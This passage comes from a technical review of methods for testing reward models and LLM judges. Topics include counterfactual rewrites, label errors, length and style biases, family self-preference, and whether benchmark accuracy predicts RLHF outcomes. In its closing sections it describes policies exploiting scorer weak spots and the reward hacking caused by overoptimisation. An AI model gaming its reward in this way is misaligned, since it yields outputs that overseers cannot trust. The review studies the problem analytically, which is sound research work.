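| First rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, as if starting with a vowel lowered the score by 2 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. In the full experiment, only reviews that started with a vowel had typing errors. As the number of errors increased, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

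The method depends on two assumptions. The first is that side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. GPT-4o corrects spelling whether it is adding the attribute or removing it, so the corrections appear in both rewrites and cancel out. The second is that the score is a sum of two parts, one for the target attribute and features that the rewriting leaves alone, and one for the side effects:

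score = f(attribute, unchanged features) + g(side effects)

Subtracting one rewrite's score from the other's leaves the difference in f plus the difference in g. If the first assumption holds, the difference in g averages to zero over many texts. It may not be zero for a given text, so a single result like the one in the table proves little.

The first assumption would probably fail for the film pitches. Removing the tailoring from a pitch tends to make it shorter, and putting it back makes it longer. These changes in length don't cancel because they go in opposite directions, so the estimate would combine the effects of tailoring and length. If the second assumption fails, the method measures the attribute's effect in cleaned-up text, which may differ from its effect in the originals.

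The attribute also has to make sense for the text. When GPT-4o had to switch the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then switch it back, it produced a question about clothes that are "annoyingly the same size".

*RATE* also compares its results with the simplest method, which takes the average score of texts with the attribute and subtracts the average score of texts without it. Across several reward models, the simple method estimated much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than *RATE* did. Longer answers in a dataset may be better in other ways, so some apparent length bias comes from the data rather than the reward model.

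### Which edits reverse a preference

*RATE* estimates one effect at a time. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) instead profiles a scorer across 15 attributes, including harmlessness, relevance, clarity and verbosity. The method starts with two replies, one of which the scorer prefers. For each attribute, GPT-4o picks out the relevant words, then rewrites the preferred reply to make it worse on that attribute. The scorer compares the rewrite with the other original reply. GPT-4o also rewrites the less preferred reply to improve it on each attribute.

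In one example, a student asks for advice about school exams. Making the preferred reply vague lowers its score, but the scorer still prefers it. Making it encourage cheating reverses the preference. Jiang and colleagues call the first kind of rewrite a semifactual and the second a counterfactual. Repeating this over many comparisons gives a rate for each attribute:

preference flip rate = comparisons that the edit reversed / all comparisons

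They calculate it separately for worsened and improved replies, since a scorer may punish a fault more than it rewards the corresponding virtue.

They sampled 500 comparisons from each of three datasets and kept those on which three small reward models agreed. On a dataset about harmful requests, one of the models, DeBERTa-large-v2, was especially sensitive to changes that made replies more harmful or less careful with sensitive matters. It was also the only one of the three whose training included that dataset, so the profile reflected a difference we would expect.

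Profiles can distinguish reward models that agree on the original pair. For example, both DeBERTa models preferred a reply that declined to look up the owner of a phone number. The older model reversed its preference when the reply became less polite or less assertive, while the newer one reversed it only when the reply became less informative or less careful about private information. Both would count as correct under ranking accuracy, though the newer model's preference depends more on privacy.

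A flip can be correct. A scorer should change its preference when an edit makes a reply encourage cheating, so the tester needs to know which edits ought to matter. Each reply is also rewritten only once, so the rewrite has the side effects that *RATE* tries to cancel.

The flip rate also depends on how far apart the original scores were. Suppose an edit always lowers the preferred reply's score by 1.0 point. If that reply leads by less than 1.0 point in 30% of one scorer's comparisons and 70% of another's, the flip rates will be 30% and 70%, even though the edit has the same effect on both scorers' scores. This could explain why the third model in the study, based on Pythia, flipped far more often than the others for every attribute when GPT-4o improved the less preferred replies in HelpSteer2, a dataset of longer answers. Recording how much each edit changes the score, relative to the scorer's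 usual gap between replies, would help to distinguish a sensitive scorer from one whose original scores were close together.

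## What can be wrong with the pairs

A confidence interval accounts only for chance in which pairs the tester sampled, so it doesn't reflect a fault shared by all of them. Making more pairs the same way narrows the interval but doesn't remove the fault. The table lists six such faults.

| Fault | Effect on measured accuracy | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| The edit failed, so the intended order is false | Pulls it towards 50%, or raises it if the scorer repeats the mistake | Blind reading of a random sample |
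| The edit changed a second quality | Raises or lowers it | Pairs in which the second quality favours the rejected text |
| The generator left a recognisable trace | Raises or lowers it | A simple classifier that looks for the trace |
| Generator, labeller and scorer share tastes | Usually raises it | A generator from another family, and human labels |
| The gap between the texts is too wide | Raises it and makes scorers look alike | Several sizes of gap, with separate results |
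| The scorer learned from pairs made the same way | Raises it | A test built by a different method |

### When the intended order is false

Suppose a share e of the pairs has a false intended order, and the scorer picks the truly better text with probability a. If its mistakes are independent of the labelling errors, then

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 10% of the pairs are labeled in the wrong order, a perfect scorer has a measured accuracy of 90%. A scorer that is right 80% of the time scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%, where the second term counts the pairs in which the scorer's mistake matches a wrong label. Random scoring stays at 50%. The gap between the perfect scorer and the 80% scorer shrinks from 20 points to 16.

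A tester who knows e can reverse the calculation:

a = (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

In practice, e is estimated from an audit, so it is uncertain. If readers find that 10 of 100 randomly chosen pairs are in the wrong order, the true rate could be from about 5.5% to 17.4%. A measured accuracy of 74% then corresponds to a true accuracy between 77% and 87%. This range does not include the sampling error in the 74% itself.

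The assumption of independence matters even more. If the 80% scorer's mistakes include every mislabelled pair, its measured accuracy is 90%, because half of its mistakes count as successes. If it ranks every mislabelled pair correctly, its measured accuracy is 70%. A labeller and a scorer that tend to make the same mistakes can therefore make the test's labels look more accurate than they are.

Generation fails often enough to matter. When Ma and colleagues built Personalized RewardBench, annotators sent back at least one answer in 156 of the 2,830 pairs (5.5%), and 26 pairs needed another round of repairs. After the repairs, annotators rated the chosen answer higher on the rubric in all but three pairs, which were ties.

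Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched for wrong labels in published tests, including RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. They collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 items. Item response theory, which comes from human testing, estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Their version is

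P(model agrees with the label) = c + (d − c) · sigmoid(k(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and k sets how sharply agreement changes with ability. The values c and d are the rates of agreement for very weak and very strong models. Land and Bikel fitted each item once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, and flagged it if d = 0 fit better. Stronger models are more likely to reject the label of a flagged item.

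They flagged 874 items, about 5% of those they fitted. The rate was below 1% on multiple-choice mathematics, 10% on the Factuality subset of RewardBench 2 and 32% on RM-Bench's hard chat pairs. GPT-5.4, which combined several strong models' opinions, classed 81% of the flagged items as mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. In one benchmark item, the answer labelled as better claims that women are expected to take the lead in Japanese business meetings.

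The 32% figure has two possible explanations. A typical hard chat pair contains a short, correct reply and a detailed one with a planted error. Land and Bikel argue that the loss of detail can outweigh the error, so the "correct" reply may not be the better one. But a bias toward detail in most of the 114 models would produce the same pattern, and RM-Bench is meant to expose that bias. Land and Bikel acknowledge that they can't rule out shared biases, and they treat a flag as a reason to review an item, not to reverse its label.

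Another check found few apparent label errors in the original RewardBench. For *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), annotators judged 50 of the items that the study's ten best models most often got wrong. Their majority votes agreed with the labels 98% of the time. Land and Bikel flagged about 4% of the items they fitted from that benchmark. Both results suggest that most of its labels are correct.

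Testers with only a few scorers don't need item response theory. When Land and Bikel cut their panel to seven models, counting disagreements with the label found errors about as well as their method. A tester can start by checking the pairs where most scorers disagree with the label. Estimating e requires a random sample, though, because those pairs leave out the wrong labels that most scorers agree with.

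### A second quality can swamp the first

Even when the intended order is correct, the two texts may differ in a way the tester didn't intend. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of one such difference, length, in *One Bias After Another*. They took a correct and an incorrect solution to each of a set of school mathematics problems. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. They then had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite the correct solutions to be longer, averaging 477 words. The table shows how often three of their five reward models scored the original and longer correct solutions above the incorrect one.

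| Reward model | Correct solution, similar length | Correct solution, much longer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |

If the chosen texts were all long, DeBERTa would appear to be the best of the three models, even though this older model scores no better than chance when the lengths match. The newer models are biased towards short replies, which Fein and colleagues attribute to training meant to stop them from favouring long ones.

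Length seems to explain most of the newer models' fall in accuracy on the longer solutions. When Fein and colleagues removed the direction in each model's internal representation that separates long solutions from short ones, accuracy on the longer solutions rose to 75.5% for AllenAI-Llama-8B and 81.4% for Skywork-Qwen-8B. Some of the fall could also come from mistakes that Llama introduced while rewriting.

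Tone can have a similar effect. Beginning a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points across the five reward models. If a generator hedges more when trying to be accurate than when told to invent facts, a test of factual accuracy could instead measure a preference for confident wording.

Double rewriting can't repair a prompt that asks for two qualities at once, as the film-pitch prompts did. A tester can measure length, count hedges, and ask readers to rate the qualities that should have stayed the same. If the ratings differ within pairs, the tester can add pairs in which the unintended difference favours the rejected text and report results for the two groups separately.

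### Looking for traces in Personalized RewardBench

A generator may also produce patterns that no reader would think to rate, such as a favourite opening or a slightly different rhythm when it follows an instruction to avoid something. Ma and colleagues checked for such patterns in three ways. Their checks are a good example for other testers, although the results don't fully support their conclusion.

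Ma and colleagues first measured word overlap with ROUGE-1, which scores how many individual words two texts share on a scale from 0 to 1. The chosen and rejected answers to the same question had an average overlap of 0.39 to 0.41, depending on the subject area. They take this as a sign that the answers are close in style. But any two answers about the same PhD problem will share words, so the figure means little without a comparison, such as the overlap between two chosen answers to one question. Even a high overlap wouldn't rule out a trace, since one recurring phrase is enough.

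Ma and colleagues also compared the answers with the rubric that describes what the user wanted. In Art, the overlap was 0.317 for chosen answers and 0.179 for rejected ones, and the other two areas were similar. They conclude that the difference between the answers is how well they meet the rubric. That is plausible, because an answer that covers a topic will usually name it. However, Gemini had the rubric in its prompt when it wrote the chosen answers and may have repeated its wording. A scorer that receives the rubric could then do well by counting shared words. This could have helped Gemini 3 Flash reach 98 to 99% with the true rubric. A baseline that always picks the answer with the greater overlap would show how much it helped.

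The next check used two classifiers given only stylistic features. One received the relative frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of". The other received the number of tokens, number of sentences, average sentence length, vocabulary variety and punctuation density. Both trained on answers to 80% of the users and predicted whether answers to the remaining users were chosen or rejected.

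| Information given to the classifier | Art | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function words | 65.0% | 64.5% | 61.4% |
| Five style measurements | 62.4% | 63.3% | 64.9% |

The pairs contain a weak stylistic clue. Ma and colleagues stress that neither classifier exceeded 65%, so style doesn't reliably give the answer away. But chance is 50%, and with hundreds of test answers in each area, results this far above it are very unlikely to be luck.

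The clue may also be stronger than the classifiers' 61 to 65% accuracy suggests, because they appear to have labelled one answer at a time, whereas a reward model only has to rank two. If a classifier's outputs for chosen and rejected answers follow two bell curves of equal width, that accuracy corresponds to roughly 66 to 71% on pairs. Most of the reward models that had no information about the user scored in or near that range. They may not have used the clue, though, because the classifiers trained on the benchmark's own answers and the reward models did not. Function words can also reflect content, since direct advice to a user probably uses "you" and "should" more often.

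The last check tested whether the reward models depend on wording. Qwen2.5-32B rewrote every answer with different vocabulary and sentence structure but the same meaning. The average overlap within pairs fell from 0.404 to 0.344, while the accuracy of six scalar reward models changed by between −2.1 and +0.8 percentage points. This is reasonable evidence that the models don't rely on Gemini's exact phrases. It is weaker evidence that they don't rely on length, number of sentences or directness, which a paraphrase may preserve. Running the style classifiers again on the paraphrased answers would have shown whether the cue they use was still present.

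The accuracies on the original answers also don't match the benchmark's main results. For four of the six models, the average over the three areas differs by about 3 to 7 points:

| Reward model | Average in the main results | "Original" in the paraphrase test | After paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-8B | 68.5% | 62.0% | 62.8% |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 59.5% | 58.3% |
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 68.0% | 67.1% |
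| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 59.7% | 60.0% |

Ma and colleagues don't explain the mismatch, which is larger than any effect of paraphrasing they found. The two tests may have used different versions of the answers or different settings. Until that is clear, the small changes after paraphrasing deserve less weight.

The checks suggest that the reward models don't depend on particular phrases. They don't rule out a stylistic shortcut in the benchmark, and the classifier results are evidence of one.

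### Reward models and the styles of particular language models

A trace matters more if the scorer already has a taste for it. Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models favour text that resembles the output of particular language models. They used 4,800 replies from 24 models and measured how predictable each reply was to ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Because ordinary prose is predictable to all of them, they subtracted what the models have in common:

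closeness to model m = predictability to m − median predictability to the other nine

Predictability here is the log-probability of the reply divided by its length in bytes. For each of five reward models, they calculated the rank correlation between this closeness and the reward.

The correlations between reward rank and closeness to one model's style averaged 0.08 to 0.12 in absolute value. Squaring them shows that about 1% of the variation in reward ranks goes with closeness to that style. For individual language models, Fein and colleagues report correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction, or 4 to 16% of the variation. The largest in their detailed results is 0.37, or about 14%.

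Suppose that closeness to the favoured style and reward both follow bell curves. The closer reply then gets the higher reward in about 53% of random pairs if the correlation is 0.1, and in about 63% if it is 0.37. This would hardly affect a pair in which one reply is dangerous and the other is a refusal, but it could determine which reply gets the higher reward in many pairs that differ by a single wrong word.

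All five reward models gave higher scores to replies that resembled Qwen2.5-7B's, including the two built on Llama. The scores from Skywork's reward model built on Qwen3-8B had a correlation of only 0.06 with Qwen3-8B's style, against 0.17 with Llama 3.1 8B's. Similarity to the model a reward model was built on therefore doesn't fully explain the pattern. A reward model's training data may matter more than the model it was built on.

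Fein and colleagues conclude that style contaminates the rewards, but their measure doesn't hold quality constant. If the replies that resembled Qwen2.5-7B's were also better, a sound reward model would score them higher too. A tester can largely avoid this problem by having one model write both texts in a pair. If the pairs need several writers, each should write the chosen text as often as the rejected one.

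### Judges and text from their own family

A judge may pick its own family's text more often than other families' because that text is better, so the difference between the two rates is a misleading measure of family favouritism. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compare replies from those families, with no model judging its own text. Measured by the difference in rates, the Qwen judge favoured its family by 16 percentage points and the Yi judge showed no favouritism. But Qwen's replies were the strongest and Yi's the weakest, so every judge tended to prefer Qwen's.

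Awuni and colleagues instead kept the writer fixed and changed the judge:

family lift = support from the same-family judge − average support from the other judges

Gemma's replies, for example, received 54.3% support from the Gemma judge and an average of 45.9% from the other three, a lift of 8.4 points. The lift was 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi and 3.4 for Llama, and it averaged 6.7 across the four models. For the pairs that had human judgements of quality, adding those judgements to the analysis did not reduce the effect.

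Familiarity may explain much of the judges' preference for text from their own model family. The judges assigned that text about twice the probability per token that they assigned other text, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues don't claim that familiarity causes the preference. Their judges are also weak by current standards, and changing the order of the replies reversed their verdict in 55.4% of pairs.

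Results from other judges vary. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to their own families after the analysis controlled for quality, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used the same kind of comparison as Awuni and colleagues and found a lift of 3.8 points for Gemma, 2.6 for Llama and −2.8 for Qwen. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) detected no family preference for any of three generators.

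The largest effect comes from medicine. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked their own family's two answers 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. One of those two answers was the judge's own, so the figure can't separate a preference for the family's answers from a preference for the judge's own. Removing the scoring rubric made little difference, as seven of the eight judges still favoured their own answers.

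A generator and scorer from different model families may still have the same preferences. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five language models, all now old, chose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same product, research paper or film. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77 to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36%.

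Żatuchin then tested whether each model had an extra preference for its own text. Across the three datasets, the estimated extra preference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. For films it was 5.4 points, but the interval ran from −1.3 to 12.1, so a moderate preference for a model's own film descriptions remains possible. The preference that the models shared was far larger.

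These findings suggest that different pairs need different controls. When one model writes both texts, a general preference for its prose should mostly cancel out, but a shared standard for what makes a text good does not, nor does a shared mistake in the labels. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both answers in every Personalized RewardBench pair, so its lead there can't come simply from preferring Gemini's text. It could come from recognising the topics it tends to leave out when told to avoid a rubric.

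A tester can check for this by building a second set of pairs with a generator from another family. One generator's pairs may simply be easier, so the tester needs to compare the related scorer with unrelated scorers on the same pairs, as Awuni and colleagues did. Changing families won't reveal a bias common to all language models, so checking for that requires human readers, especially for appeal.

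### Gaps that are too wide

Pairs that every scorer ranks correctly don't help to compare the scorers. Suppose 150 of 200 pairs are that easy, and on the other 50 scorer A is right 90% of the time and scorer B 70%. Both scorers then look excellent, with overall accuracies of 97.5% and 92.5%, and the difference between them shrinks from 20 points to 5.

Before their analysis, Land and Bikel removed 1,685 items, 8% of the total, on which every generative model gave the same answer. Most of these answers were right, and a large share of the items came from safety tests. The filters removed about a third of RM-Bench's easy safety pairs but only 2% of its hard mathematics pairs.

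Scores can drop on a new benchmark because its format is harder, even if the gaps haven't narrowed. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original. Most of RewardBench 2 requires picking the best of four replies, and that format alone could lower a scorer's accuracy from 90% on pairs to about 73%, which would account for most of the drop.

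The way a text was made can also widen the gap. Malik and colleagues found that reward models detected prompted errors more easily than natural ones. With a narrower gap, readers are more likely to dispute which text is better. It's safer to include several sizes of gap, such as one, three and six factual errors, and report accuracy for each. A simple baseline, or an older scorer that isn't under test, can identify pairs that are too easy.

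### Training on the same kind of pairs

A reward model may pass because it has already learned to recognize the kind of edit used to make the test pairs. CROME, for example, trains reward models on replies that Gemini has degraded in one quality at a time. Such a model should do well on new pairs made this way, even if they share no text with its training data and the model is no better at detecting natural faults.

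*Preference Leakage* (2025) describes a similar problem in the evaluation of language models. A judge may give inflated scores to a model trained on synthetic data if the judge is related to the model that generated the data. The corresponding risk for a reward model is that the same language model supplied its training preferences and labelled the test.

A good scorer should often disagree with wrong labels, so one that agrees with them may have learned patterns specific to the benchmark. Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B agreed with 78% of the labels flagged as wrong in preference benchmarks, against 38% for other reward models. If 10% of a test's labels were wrong and two scorers ranked every other pair correctly, those rates would give them scores of 97.8% and 93.8%, a 4-point difference due only to the wrong labels.

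Land and Bikel suggest that Skywork's training data may overlap with the benchmarks, or that its developers may have optimised for them. They couldn't check, because Skywork has not released the data for this version. Many flagged labels favour a short, correct reply over a detailed one with an error, and Fein and colleagues found that this same reward model tends to score long solutions lower. It might instead agree with those labels because it scores short replies higher, or because it gives correctness the most weight. Repeating the comparison on flagged pairs of equal length would help to separate these explanations.

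Searching public training data for copied test items is worthwhile, but it won't show whether the training and test pairs were made by the same method. To check for that, the tester needs pairs from a different generator, with different source texts and a different kind of edit. If the scorer was trained on single-word substitutions, for example, the new test could use errors from real summaries. A large fall in accuracy might still mean that the new pairs are harder, so the tester should also run scorers that were trained on neither kind of pair. If their accuracy falls by much less, part of the first scorer's original accuracy probably came from training on pairs made the same way as the test pairs.

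## Whether a scorer that passes also works in training

A test with correct labels and several kinds of pairs can still miss rare replies that the scorer overrates, and optimisation makes those replies more common. Suppose that one in 1,000 of a policy's replies contains a quirk that makes the scorer rate it above every reply without the quirk. A test with 200 rejected texts sampled from that policy would contain no such reply 82% of the time. Best-of-N would select an overrated reply in 1.6% of cases with 16 samples, but in 63% with 1,000. Reinforcement learning can do more damage because rewarding the quirk makes the policy produce it more often.

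Researchers usually test a scorer by its accuracy on a fixed set of preference pairs. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) points out that it is still unclear whether this accuracy predicts how well a policy will perform.

### How quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), using models that are now outdated. Collecting human ratings for every policy would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised policies against the smaller models, and tracked the large model's score, which they called the gold reward. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold reward rose, levelled off and then fell.

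They described the gain in gold reward with two formulas, in which d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

gain with best-of-N = d · (α − β · d)

gain with reinforcement learning = d · (α − β · log d)

The constant α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly the scorer's errors cancel the improvement. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gain from best-of-N peaks at 1.0 when d is 2 and returns to zero when d is 4. The KL divergence of best-of-N is at most about log N − (N − 1)/N, so the peak in this made-up example corresponds to about 150 samples. In the experiments, larger scorers and more training comparisons allowed a higher gold reward.

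A pair test on ordinary replies mainly provides evidence about the start of this curve. Two scorers with the same ranking accuracy could have very different values of β, because β depends on replies that become common only after a lot of optimisation.

### An accurate scorer can teach slowly

A scorer can also fail in training without misranking anything. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow if the scorer gives nearly the same score to every reply the policy is likely to write. They measure how much the scores differ by the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores across the policy's own replies to a prompt.

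An invented example shows why it matters. A policy writes one of four replies to a prompt, each with a probability of 25%:

| Reply | True quality | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.03 | 0.90 |

Scorer A ranks all six possible pairs correctly. Scorer B correctly ranks only the three pairs that include reply 4, so its accuracy is 50%. But its reward variance is 0.125, 1,000 times that of scorer A.

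In a simple policy with one adjustable number (a logit) for each reply, a training step changes that number by

step size · probability of the reply · (its score − the average score)

With a step size of 1, one step with scorer B raises the probability of reply 4 from 25% to 28.9%, and the average true quality from 2.5 to 2.57. With scorer A, the probability rises only to 25.1% and the average quality to 2.503. Scorer B is less accurate, but it improves the policy about 20 times as much in this step because it strongly favours reply 4, which matters most.

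Razin and colleagues' theorem gives a minimum training time proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. All else equal, a variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum ten times longer.

A developer could fix scorer A by multiplying its scores by 30, and Razin and colleagues put all their scorers on a common scale for this reason. Rescaling doesn't help if a scorer uses most of its range on texts that the policy never writes. For example, a scorer might separate excellent replies from gibberish by a wide margin but barely distinguish between the competent replies of a modern policy. The policy would learn slowly from this scorer despite its large margins on easy synthetic pairs.

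Best-of-N doesn't have this problem, because it uses only the ranking. If a developer samples two replies from the policy in the example and keeps the higher-scoring one, the average true quality is 3.13 with scorer A and 2.63 with scorer B. Razin and colleagues note that a perfectly accurate scorer is always optimal for best-of-N.

### Accuracy on whose replies?

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained five scorers on different mixtures of pairs. Some pairs contained replies sampled from the policy, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, and others contained existing replies from UltraFeedback. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgement. They made a sixth scorer by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The table shows three of the five trained scorers and the compressed one.

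| Scorer | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's replies | Accuracy on UltraFeedback replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| No pairs from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training with the compressed scorer raised ArmoRM's rating of the policy more slowly than training with less accurate scorers did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), one of the trained scorers worked better than ArmoRM itself. With longer training, an imperfect scorer again made the true reward level off sooner, and the reward could fall.

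Across the six scorers, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the improvement in true reward after one epoch. Accuracy on UltraFeedback correlated at −0.51, partly because the six included a perfect scorer designed to make training slow. Razin and colleagues warn that the relationship can differ with other scorers. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94.

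The last two columns matter more for pair tests. Razin and colleagues found that scorers with high accuracy on the UltraFeedback replies but low accuracy on the policy's own replies worked poorly in training and tended to cause reward hacking. A tester who used only the UltraFeedback replies would still rank the scorer in the third row well above the one in the first. Most synthetic pairs also contain text that the policy didn't write, so they could mislead a tester in the same way.

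In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public scorers and found that the best scorer also depends on the policy. RM-Gemma-2B, which had the lowest RewardBench score of the four, had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in the scores it assigned. But it was too inaccurate to produce the largest rise in true reward.

### Some errors do no harm

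Ranking accuracy counts every misranked pair equally, but *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that errors can have very different effects on training. An error on a reply that the policy almost never writes has almost no effect. An error that leaves a reply's score below the policy's starting average also usually has almost no effect, unless the reply is one of the best.

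The more surprising result is that a scoring error can help training. Suppose a policy writes a bad reply 69% of the time, a mediocre one 30% and an excellent one 1%, with true qualities of 0, 0.5 and 1. The average quality is 0.16. A training step raises each reply in proportion to its probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the average. With correct scores, that is 0.30 × 0.34 = 0.102 for the mediocre reply and only 0.01 × 0.84 = 0.0084 for the excellent one. The policy improves quickly at first, but it can then stall because it nearly always writes the mediocre reply.

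If the scorer wrongly gives the mediocre reply a 0, the average falls to 0.01. The excellent reply now gets a push of 0.0099, and the mediocre one gets a slight push down. Early progress is slower, but the policy is less likely to get stuck. A pair test would count the tie between the mediocre and bad replies as a failure.

The proofs cover a simplified policy with a single prompt and training steps that are calculated exactly. Shang and colleagues also designed versions of ranking accuracy that give more weight to harmful errors, and tried them with Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. These versions usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak.

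### Human votes on nine trained policies

The experiments with ArmoRM show how another reward model rates a policy, not how people rate it. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had people compare trained policies. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), also avoids synthetic edits because, they argue, altering a good reply or changing the prompt to force an error produces faults unlike those that arise in training.

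PPE has two parts. The first contains 16,038 pairs of replies from Chatbot Arena, with votes from 6,120 people. The second contains 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, mainly in mathematics, science, code and general knowledge, and 32 replies to each prompt from a single model. The model was not told to make errors, and a program labels each reply right or wrong.

The 32 replies also allow a test of best-of-N. On a set of coding problems, many scorers selected a smaller share of correct programs as the number of samples grew. Gao and colleagues described the same overoptimisation, but they measured it with a gold reward model instead of unit tests.

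Frick and colleagues then chose nine leading scorers and used each to train a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The starting model wrote 16 replies to each of 8,000 prompts. For each scorer, they took the highest-scored reply to each prompt as the chosen reply and a randomly selected one as the rejected reply, then trained a copy on these pairs with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the trained models without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes in six days.

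All nine scorers were popular and had good results on RewardBench. The policies trained with them had Arena scores from 1,172 to 1,216, so the best would beat the worst in about 56% of votes. The original model scored 1,178. Four of the nine scorers produced policies that scored slightly lower than this, though within the margins of error.

Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between PPE and the Arena scores of nine policies. Accuracy on the human preference pairs was the best single predictor of the Arena scores. A scorer's performance in its weakest categories predicted them better than its average did, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak spot. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena scores.

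With only nine policies, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. The correlation is probably also too high, because Frick and colleagues compared many measures and subject areas. Most of the training prompts, the preference pairs and the final votes came from Chatbot Arena, so PPE had an advantage in predicting what that site's users would like. The negative result for RewardBench may be partly due to the selection of scorers, since a test can't show much about scorers that all do well on it.

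The study is therefore modest evidence for using natural replies but weak evidence against synthetic pairs in general, because it didn't compare natural and edited versions of the same test. DPO also trained the policy on replies that the starting model had already written, so the policy had less chance to find and exploit a scorer's errors than it would in reinforcement learning.

### The same scorers in best-of-N and reinforcement learning

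RewardBench 2, which mixes natural replies with prompted errors, shows more clearly how much it matters how a scorer is used. Malik and colleagues ran best-of-16 with 113 scorers on tasks in mathematics, code, instruction following and factual knowledge. The scorers' RewardBench 2 averages had a correlation of 0.87 with their best-of-16 results. Of the benchmark's six parts, Factuality had the highest correlation.

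The experiment used a fairly weak policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT. With stronger policies, more of the 16 replies were correct, which left less room for the scorers to improve the results, and results on different tasks no longer correlated with each other. The correlation of 0.87 may therefore not hold for a strong policy.

Malik and colleagues trained the same starting policy with 17 scorers, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method that limits how far each update can change the policy. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The ranges in the table show the lowest and highest results in each group.

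| Scorers | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu models, with matching training prompts | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three built on Tulu, trained on deliberately reversed preferences | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu, trained on different prompts | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

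The three scorers built on Llama had the highest RewardBench 2 scores of the 17 and worked best for best-of-16 sampling, but they barely improved the policy when used for PPO. Among the nine scorers in the first row, RewardBench 2 scores differed by almost 19 points, with almost no effect on the policy, and the best result came from a scorer that got only 55.5 on the benchmark.

Calculated from the published figures, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results is about 0.72 across all 17 scorers, but about −0.72 without the three trained on reversed preferences. The benchmark can identify a very bad scorer, but in this experiment, choosing the highest-scoring of the others would have been a mistake. RM-Bench, PPE and the original RewardBench showed the same pattern, so it occurred with both edited and natural pairs.

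Malik and colleagues conclude that a scorer for reinforcement learning should come from the same line of models as the policy. The gap between scorers from the same line and other scorers remained when they repeated the runs with a weaker KL penalty. They advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the reward model itself.

A scorer may not always need to match the policy's model. In the human votes on DPO policies, a scorer built on InternLM2 produced one of the best Llama policies. Malik and colleagues tested only three mismatched scorers, all built on the same model, and didn't establish why those scorers failed. One possible reason is low reward variance on the policy's replies, which they could have measured.

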